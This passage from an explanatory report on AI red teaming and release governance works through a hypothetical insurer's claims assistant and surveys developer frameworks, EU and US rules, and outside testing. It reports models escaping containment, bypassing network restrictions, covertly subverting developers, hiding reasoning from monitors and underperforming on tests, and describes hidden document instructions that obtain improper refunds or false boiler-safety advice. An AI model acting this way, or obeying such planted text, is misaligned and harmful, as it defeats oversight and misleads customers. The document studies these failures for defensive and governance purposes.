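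The other requirements must be tested again too, because a fix can break something that worked. Anthropic acknowledged that its new filter for the Amazon technique flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. For F1, the insurer reruns its sample of ordinary refund requests and counts the customers who now wait longer or get nothing. It should check scanned letters and clumsy translations separately, since a filter might flag them by mistake.

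The amount of retesting depends on where the repair was made. A change to the payment software doesn't affect the model's medical advice, so a small check of S1 should be enough. After retraining, the doctors would have to read at least 3,000 new conversations, because the old sample came from the previous version of the model. This is a good reason to prefer a repair outside the model when either kind would work. But the repair for F2 adds a filter to medical replies, so S1 needs a full new sample anyway.

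All of these tests lose their value if the engineers used them to build the fix. A filter trained on the testers' 50 invoices will probably recognise them even if it misses others. Cunningham and colleagues tested their filters on attacks by people whose work was not in the training data. Separating the data by person is stricter than separating it by document, because one tester's attacks tend to resemble each other. The researchers were less strict when they combined two filters, because they used the test data to choose the weights. Equal weights would have done nearly as well, so this probably made little difference.

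The insurer can give every attack that some of its testers wrote to a colleague who does not work on the repair. She runs them and tells the engineers only the score. Engineers who try ten versions and keep the best-scoring one have still partly fitted it to her attacks, so she will need new attacks after a few rounds.

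## How organisations set rules for release

The insurer has chosen repairs for F1, the hidden instruction that obtained a refund, and F2, the reply that told a customer with chest pain to wait. A new team still has to attack the payment check, and the doctors have to read a fresh sample of conversations. This will take weeks, but the sales department wants to launch the claims assistant now. If the insurer has not agreed in advance who decides whether to launch and on what grounds, it will probably launch on schedule even if these checks are unfinished.

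### The parts of a release rule

A release gate is a point that a system may not pass until someone has reviewed specified evidence. The insurer could set one gate before customers may use the assistant and another before it may pay refunds.

Organisations have to set the pass marks before they run the tests. Directors who are still choosing a limit can see six improper refunds in 300 attempts as a good result. The insurer wrote S1, C1 and R1 before testing, so nobody can now argue that C1 was always meant to allow a few forbidden payments.

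One named person should decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If eight people share that decision, each can assume that somebody else checked the evidence. The insurer assigns the decision to its chief executive.

The chief executive has promised the owners a launch date, so she should not be the only person who can stop the release. The chief medical adviser, the head of information security and the finance director may each hold the system back until it has been shown to meet the requirement they are responsible for. The chief executive cannot overrule them alone, but she can appeal to the board.

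Anyone who disagrees with the decision writes down why, and the insurer keeps the objection with the record of the decision. If the assistant later harms someone, an investigator can see whether anyone predicted the harm and what answer they got. The record also shows which predicted harms did not occur.

The insurer also needs conditions for reopening the release decision, because the assistant, its customers and its attackers will all change. It should reopen the decision when the supplier releases a new model, when the assistant gains a new feature or when an attack succeeds, and on a fixed date if none of these happens.

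### The choices at a gate

| Decision | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The system meets every requirement | Real use exposes failures that the tests missed |
| Release to limited users | The danger depends on who uses the system | Trusted users reveal little about attackers |
| Release without a feature | One action or topic causes the danger | The same weakness does harm by another route |
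| Delay | Nobody can isolate the danger, or evidence is missing | Customers wait, and managers press for a lower pass mark |
| Withdraw | A serious failure appears after release | Customers already depend on the system |

Large developers now often release a model to a limited group of users first, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). For the insurer, a trial among 500 of its own employees would help with F1, because it would keep most fraudsters away, but not with F2, because an employee with chest pain would be in as much danger as any customer. The trial would also be a poor test of the repair for F1, because few employees send the company poisoned invoices.

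A developer can withdraw a system only while still controlling it. The insurer can switch off its assistant, but a company that has published a model's files cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

### Three companies' written rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published rules for their most capable models. The main texts are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google applied its framework to one model in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

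| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that count | Signs of severe harm through biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | Signs of catastrophe through weapons, sabotage by AI or automated research | Signs of misuse, such as weapons and cyberattacks, or of misalignment |
| Trigger and response | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | Each threshold calls for a stated plan and a strong argument for safety | Critical levels, with lower tracked levels as an earlier warning |
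| Who decides | Chief executive, on advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Corporate governance bodies, in earlier versions |
| Left to judgement | When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk | What counts as a strong argument, and whether benefits justify the risk | What to do when tests cannot rule a level out |

All three sets of rules concern disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from F1, F2 and the false advice about the boiler would fall far below that threshold, and OpenAI deals with smaller harms under other policies. A company that buys one of these models therefore cannot rely on the developer's release rules to protect its customers.

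### OpenAI's thresholds and stage reviews

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds: High, for a model that worsens an existing danger, and Critical, for one that creates a new kind. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

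OpenAI uses red teaming at two points in this process. Automated tests first indicate whether a model may have reached a threshold, and OpenAI can then ask experts to probe it in more depth. The experts work with a version that rarely refuses, because the aim is to find out what the model can do. Later, testers attack the safeguards. OpenAI may argue that users cannot extract the dangerous ability, that it will catch misusers in time, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. Testers might check the first claim by measuring how much effort a successful jailbreak takes, and the second by counting how many accounts they can open before OpenAI notices.

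OpenAI's framework requires staff to choose an efficacy threshold, or pass mark, for each safeguard, but it gives no figures. Outsiders can therefore check that OpenAI has a method for setting pass marks, but not how demanding they are.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and accepts the residual risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members. Under the framework, he can decide without them, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it.

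The formal power to stop a release lies above him. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the committee can also delay a release until a model meets safety criteria. These powers are an effective check only if the directors learn of a problem in time. OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary or report a suspected breach. OpenAI has no explicit duty to record minority views within the group, but could easily add one.

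The review reopens if there is reasonable evidence that a safeguard is failing, or if the way people can use a model changes significantly, for example if OpenAI lets customers retrain it.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, The Free Press Journal reports. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was on hold. The April 2025 version of the framework still appears to be the latest published. OpenAI had good reason to revise it, because it contains almost nothing about the safeguards a Critical model needs. But a company that rewrites its rules when a model reaches a threshold is setting the standard after seeing the model's results.

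OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews that begin well before release. A model starts in isolated research environments, then goes to employees for practical work, and finally to outside users, and it needs a review before each move. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet know how the model behaves. As access widens, the model's alignment and the controls around it matter more.

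OpenAI also uses red teaming to test containment. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents from which they should be isolated. These tests are a response to the failure of its sandbox in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has also built a control that halts model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop a run. The control is part of the shared infrastructure, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

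These gates are an improvement, since a model can do harm before it has any customers. But the November post is vaguer about who decides. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework requires the group to assess every release within its scope.

### Anthropic's changed pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made a much firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

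Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay, if necessary, until it matches their precautions.

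The promise is narrower than it looks, because "highly capable" refers only to a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If a model could help a well-funded team invent a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research, neither promise would apply, even if Anthropic were far ahead of everyone else. Anthropic does promise to protect such a model at least as well as its current ones, but it does not promise to wait until the protection is good enough.

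Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the listed situations. Anthropic (2026) corrected this in version 3.1, explaining that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The clarification adds no commitment, since every company has that freedom.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had expressly kept the right to do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The old pledge was indeed less binding than many people thought, but it still had some force. Anthropic would have had to break or rewrite a public promise to continue, and critics would have noticed, whereas the new policy allows it to continue without doing either.

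Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they behave, what safeguards are in place and what risk remains, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The evidence includes results from red teaming and from programmes that reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic aims for its internal red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in those programmes together. Measuring the team's skill is sensible because finding no jailbreaks is weak evidence of safety if the testers were poor.

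Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide on development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic does not publish the report with each model, so the report is not itself a condition of release. However, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant releases.

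Anthropic's written policy covers dissent more thoroughly than OpenAI's. Internal criticism of a Risk Report goes to the two decision-makers, then to the board and the trust. At least 200 employees see the full report. Staff can report breaches anonymously and can send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

The new policy's flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic has broken it. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late under its original rules, and that some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The new policy calls for a "strong argument", which is harder to check than a deadline. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds required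 assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Google's tracked levels, and the argument from competitors

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company added lower, tracked levels for weapons and misalignment, and raised the required security for three kinds of dangerous ability to "level 2+". The lower levels give the company time to prepare before a model reaches a critical one.

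The Argon report covers the steps Google takes for each danger. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google models the threat, assesses the critical and tracked levels, adds fixed tests and has independent outsiders run tests. It also looks for signs that the model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose.

Google's process for turning these results into a decision is harder to follow. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the model card's statement that red team results "satisfied required launch thresholds" and complains that he often could not tell what the scores in the longer report meant. Without knowing the thresholds, a reader cannot tell a demanding test from one the model was bound to pass.

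OpenAI and Anthropic both let competitors' actions affect the standards they set for releasing their own systems. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in it.

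There is some logic to this, because if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, withholding a second prevents less harm. But two companies that reason this way can each justify a lower standard by pointing to the other. OpenAI's conditions slow this decline in standards but don't rule it out, since its rival can lower its own standard next. The argument also doesn't apply to most ordinary products. If a customer follows bad advice about chest pain from an insurer's assistant, they are no safer because another insurer's assistant gives the same advice.

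### How a safety case uses a finding

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "this assistant cannot pay the wrong person". The argument explains why the claim should be true, and each step needs evidence.

A failed attack can be evidence for the case, and a successful one raises doubt about a particular part of it. F1 contradicts the claim that no document can cause a forbidden payment, so the insurer has to change either the assistant or the claim. F2 leaves too little evidence for S1 but does not contradict it. If the doctors turn out to miss dangerous answers, the insurer needs a larger sample but has nothing new to repair. A list of findings ranked by severity would not show these differences.

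thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces four claims that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, will examine at OpenAI. They concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Training did not reward it, strong red teaming does not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The four depend on one another. If a model can hide its reasoning, monitors may miss an attempt, and a record of no attempts is then weaker evidence. A red team that broke the last claim would therefore damage the others as well, even if it never saw a model misbehave.

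OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its guidelines include thresholds that block a run if a model too often recognises that it is in a test. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

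A tidy argument can hide missing evidence, as AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine did. A reviewer who had asked for the evidence behind the failure probability in that analysis might have stopped the machine's release.

### The insurer's case

The insurer cannot yet claim that the full assistant is acceptably safe, so it tries a smaller claim: the assistant may answer questions and read documents for all customers, provided that clerks pay the refunds and staff answer anyone who mentions a symptom. The reviewers break this smaller claim down as follows.

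| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot pay anyone | The payment software rejects every order from it, including the six that succeeded in F1 | It still obeys some hidden instructions, and might mark a false claim as approved for a clerk to pay | Remove its right to change claim records |
| It cannot disclose another customer's file | No disclosure in 40 hours of attack | One failed campaign says little about the next team | Let the database open only the file of the customer in the conversation |
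| Dangerous medical advice stays within S1 | A routing program sends symptom conversations to staff and missed 60 of 3,000 | F2, and the missed conversations may be the worst ones | Calculate how bad they would have to be |
| It does not call a dangerous home safe | None | The boiler attack worked in 14 of 20 attempts | Discard text that a person could not see, and send these questions to staff too |

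The last row shows why the exercise is useful. F1 and F2 each had an owner and a planned repair, but the boiler attack broke no written requirement, so it was not in the launch plan. Switching off refunds would not have protected a family with a faulty boiler. When the reviewers tried to list everything a customer might rely on, they found a claim with no evidence for it and a serious finding against it.

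The routing program misses 2 per cent of the symptom conversations in the sample. With 95 per cent confidence, its true miss rate is below 2.5 per cent. If *d* is the share of missed conversations that end in dangerous advice, S1 requires:

0.025 × *d* ≤ 0.001, so *d* ≤ 0.04

The claim therefore holds unless more than 1 in 25 missed conversations goes badly wrong. The earlier test put the upper bound on that rate at 1 in 630 for symptom conversations in general. Missed conversations could go badly wrong 25 times as often as that and the assistant would still meet S1, as long as real customers describe their symptoms much as the people in the sample did.

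The people who take over can also make mistakes. They follow a script from the doctors. The assistant's handover message begins by telling the customer to call an ambulance in an emergency, so that nobody with chest pain waits in a queue.

The restrictions take a lot of staff time. If 10,000 conversations a month mention symptoms and each takes six minutes to handle, staff need 1,000 hours a month. Clerks need another 400 hours to approve all the refunds.

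The finance director objects to the second figure. At 200 attempts a month, F1 would cost 1,600 euros, and the clerks cost more than that if they earn over 4 euros an hour. She wants to install the new payment check and switch refunds on immediately. The head of information security replies that nobody knows how many attempts there will be, that no outsider has attacked the check, and that C1 is not a limit on costs. He holds back the refunds, as the release rule allows. The chief executive decides not to appeal, accepts the remaining risk and files the finance director's calculation with the decision.

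She releases the assistant with refunds switched off and symptom conversations sent to staff. The insurer can lift the two restrictions separately. It will switch refunds back on when the payment check passes its retest, including the 40 hours of attack by a new team. The assistant will handle symptom conversations again when the doctors have read a full new sample with the medical filter in place and S1 is met. Staff will keep handling questions about dangers in the home until the insurer has written and tested a requirement for them.

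The organisation reconsiders the entire release decision when the supplier provides a new model or after three months. If anyone reproduces the disclosure of a customer's file, the security team switches off document reading the same day, before meeting to discuss it.

### Is it theatre?

Red teaming is only for show if no finding could have changed the release. The testers may work hard and report honestly, but the company would have launched anyway and can now use their report to impress the public.

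*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues that the public came to accept companies' safety claims because of the practices built around testing, not because the tests can provide the safety they seem to offer. Even a simple program can have more possible paths than anyone can test, so a good test record only supports a prediction about how the program will behave. Language models are even harder to test. The paper concludes that these practices help sustain the commercial development of systems whose trustworthiness nobody can guarantee.

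Red teaming can still be more than a show of safety if a bad result has consequences. Crash tests cannot guarantee that a car is safe in every accident, but they serve a purpose if a manufacturer has to redesign a car that fails.

David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI, argues that releasing systems and fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. His complaint is that too many of the company's findings come from failures in use, not that it ignores them.

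The developers' best reply is that they have stopped work over safety concerns, even when this put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them bypassed its network restrictions on 20 September 2026, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Developers can also say that a red team's influence is mostly invisible, since engineers fix many of the problems it finds long before a release decision.

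The 11-day halt is weak evidence about red teaming because it followed a real escape during training. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model is much better evidence. The claim that nothing could stop an OpenAI release is no longer credible, but in both cases the company's leaders chose to stop and could have chosen otherwise. The clearest automatic stop in the three sets of rules was OpenAI's halt for Critical models, and the company is rewriting the framework that contains it.

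A company's promise to stop would be more credible if outsiders could see the standard its models must meet. In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each agreed capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

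The insurer can do better with little effort, because its requirements fit on one page. It can give S1, C1 and R1 to its outside auditor before the testers start. After the tests, the auditor can compare them with the results and with what the assistant is allowed to do on launch day.

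## What laws and outside testers require

The insurer's auditor has seen S1, C1 and R1 only because the insurer chose to show them to him. He cannot demand the test results or stop the launch because of them. A government can give itself both powers, and the European Union has gone much further in doing so than the United States.

### Adversarial testing under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to do adversarial testing. These models can do many kinds of work and are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

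Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce those risks. It also requires adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers may use their own staff for the tests, so the evidence the Act requires need not be independent.

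| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duty to test, for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce it, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duty, for models released before 2 August 2025 |

The Commission can demand a developer's documents and evaluate its model, either directly or through independent experts it appoints. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through an API or to the source code. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, which is a weakness if the model's files are made public, because a recall cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

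The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. They may sign it or show compliance in some other way. Its safety and security chapter has one commitment on safety measures and another on security measures. Safety measures limit what the model does, for example by filtering its answers or training it to refuse. They must withstand jailbreaks, so a red team tests them by attacking the model. Security measures protect the model from theft and unauthorised access, including by the company's own employees, and a red team tests them by attacking the company that holds the model.

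The Code therefore treats resistance to jailbreaks as part of safety, whereas Qi and colleagues regard a successful jailbreak as a security failure. A supplier could truthfully tell buyers that its model has excellent "security" in the Code's sense even if the model follows every instruction hidden in an invoice.

The Code also asks for more independence than the Act does. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to their own evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable because few such evaluators exist, but a developer may also fail to find one because it offers little time or access.

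These duties fall on the model's supplier, so they don't require the insurer to attack its claims assistant. The Code also focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The Act separately requires "high-risk" systems to resist attack, but the only insurance systems on its list are those used to assess risks and set prices for life and health cover, so a claims assistant is probably exempt from that requirement.

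### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for testing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

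Under Trump's AI safety order, a developer who takes part in the voluntary review can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The order expressly does not require developers to obtain a licence, permit or clearance. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that binding rules would have to come from Congress.

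The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, although Prairie Public describes them as coming before public release. If those partners then use the model for two months and the developer changes its safeguards, the public will get a version the government may never have tested.

Lawyers doubt that the arrangement is as voluntary as it looks. The law firm alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls it voluntary "in form" but notes how much official structure it sets up. A summary on the legal site Mondaq (2026) warns that developers who stay out risk scrutiny from security agencies and damage to their reputation. The government also has other powers that may make companies feel less free to refuse a request. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier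 models for 19 days while officials were still designing the framework.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework on time, but the official gave no details. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had disclosed neither the metrics nor a starting date. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished. None of the later coverage or proposals discussed here indicates that it has since been published.

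There are good reasons to keep some of a government benchmark secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train their models on published questions, deliberately or not, and the scores would mean little.

These reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions but not to the rules around them. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. Her proposals would not reveal how to pass the test. She wants a developer to be able to predict, before a training run is complete, whether the model will face review. She also asks for a written decision, a right of appeal, annual figures on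 reviews and their outcomes, and release by default when time runs out, unless officials name the law that allows them to hold the model longer.

Congress may not learn much either. Hickok finds no requirement to give Congress an unclassified summary, and no role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. So nobody outside the process can check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

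### The testing centre that stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, used to publish assessments of AI models. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing them while they implemented the order, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. The sources said the centre was still testing models internally.

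Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found in November that the centre had still not resumed publication. The centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some observers think this could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry.

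The halt makes outsiders depend on developers for news of government tests. When CAISI judged the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 extremely strong, the public learned this from Anthropic, which did not give the figures. A company has little reason to announce a bad result as quickly.

### What a cyber test leaves out

The framework's tests measure one kind of danger, the offensive cyber capabilities of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out that the order imposes no general duty to test and adds no protection for consumers, for privacy or against discrimination.

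The insurer's findings show how large the gap is. A model that is bad at hacking can still give dangerous advice. The cyber benchmark measures how well a model attacks computers, so the reply that told a customer with chest pain to wait would not affect the score. Neither would the advice to relight a dangerous boiler, even though an attacker caused it, because the benchmark does not measure how easily a stranger's document can mislead the model.

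In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, developed with the government body CAISSI. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either legitimate work or a weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models answered half of the questions correctly on average, and the best about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

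DualChem is a fixed set of questions, so it shows how models behave when nobody adapts to their refusals. Agents need a different kind of test, because a tester who checks only the final result can miss mistakes made along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher interviewed by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process.

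### The case against mandatory review

Opponents of review mainly argue that it causes delays. An early version of the order gave the government 90 days with a model, and the White House called off a signing planned for May. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, had lobbied against it overnight. Trump explained that he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. Sacks has also warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whichever agency runs it.

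Delay is a real drawback of reviewing models before release, particularly for models that help defenders find software flaws before criminals do. This is a reason to limit how long a review takes. A fixed time limit, after which the model is released by default, would keep the drawback small, as long as the testers can learn something useful in that time.

Others worry about abuse. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the government's role in choosing early users could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. This objection is harder to answer, because a mandatory review would give the same officials more power.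 Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger but not remove it. They would also help under the present voluntary scheme, where officials can pressure a company without making a decision it could appeal.

A review can also reassure people too much. De Mooy writes that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them say that their models completed the 30-day review. Customers might then assume that a model is safe, when the NSA has examined only its ability to hack.

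### Audit laws

State and city laws can require independent evidence without giving anyone the power to block an AI system. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has since January 2026 required large developers to disclose how far they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that uses none must say so, but doesn't have to hire any.

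New York City's Local Law 144 goes further, but only for automated hiring tools. An employer may not use one unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the company that makes it. However, the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool. An audit law for red teaming would have the same problem unless it specified what happens after a failure.

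De Mooy describes a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would add independent audits and security tests for frontier systems.

### Four kinds of tester

| | Developer's own team | Contracted outsiders | Government testers | Independent public testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Deepest, including unfinished versions without safeguards | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the developer offers, or what the law lets them demand | Usually the ordinary product |
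| Independence | Low, because their employer wants to release | Moderate, because the developer can end the arrangement | Free of the developer's money, but exposed to politics | High, though some also sell testing |
| Publication | Developer decides | Often needs the developer's approval | Officials decide, and may classify results | Testers decide, and may hold back dangerous details |
| Checking fixes | Can retest every version | Only if the developer invites them back | Only while access lasts | Can replay attacks on the product, but cannot see what changed |

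Outside testers who get more access to a model tend to have less independence. METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards only after agreeing to let OpenAI approve what it published. FAR.AI ranked several companies' models without such terms, but it could not look inside the models. The Associated Press notes that the leading AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations altogether.

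Checking fixes is the most neglected of the four properties. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, neither verified the repairs that followed. A law that requires a test before release but no retest of the repaired system would leave this gap, since people use the repaired version.

The insurer can avoid most of these problems when it hires the new team for C1. The contract can give the team a second round of testing after any repair and let it publish whether the assistant passed. It should set the fee in advance, so that payment doesn't depend on the result. The insurer's own testers still have an advantage because they can attack every version of the assistant, not only the two that the outsiders see.

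### Proposals for better outside evidence

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, based its recommendations on a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and companies. The participants agreed that there were no best practices for AI red teaming.

CSET wants testers to state what an exercise is supposed to measure. If they are testing a model's safeguards, they should also attack a version without them for comparison. CSET also suggests using edit distance, the number of small changes that turn one text into another, to measure how much an attack has to change to get past a new version of the model. Edit distance is easy to compute but can mislead. Translating an attack into French changes almost every word but takes no skill, and a three-word change might take a week to find. The time or money an attacker spends is a better measure.

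CSET also wants to be able to compare how well two systems were tested. One way to judge this is to plant a known weakness and see whether the testers find it, as the insurer could do in a copy of its assistant.

CSET recommends testing whole systems, retesting them as they change, and adding limited releases and public exercises to learn how people use them. It also suggests listing what a model may do instead of everything it may not do. Such a list suits the insurer's payment software, which can pay approved claims and reject everything else, but would be hard to write for a chatbot that answers any question.

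CSET asks companies to disclose enough for outsiders to judge a red-teaming exercise, and wants NIST to collect best practices. CSET also considers making developers liable for harm, which would give them a reason to test properly. But it admits that harm from an AI's output is hard to quantify, and that liability may not make companies more open. A company that fears a lawsuit might prefer not to record its findings.

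*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes changes to the order. It objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

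This would be a clear improvement, because someone with technical expertise could catch the NSA's mistakes. But the centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They could more easily find errors in the benchmark than object in public to how officials used it.

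A second proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would create a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This overstates the case, since government institutes and public testers also examine models, but the concern is sound because an evaluator who needs the next contract from the same developer has a reason to be lenient.

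### Published standards and drafts

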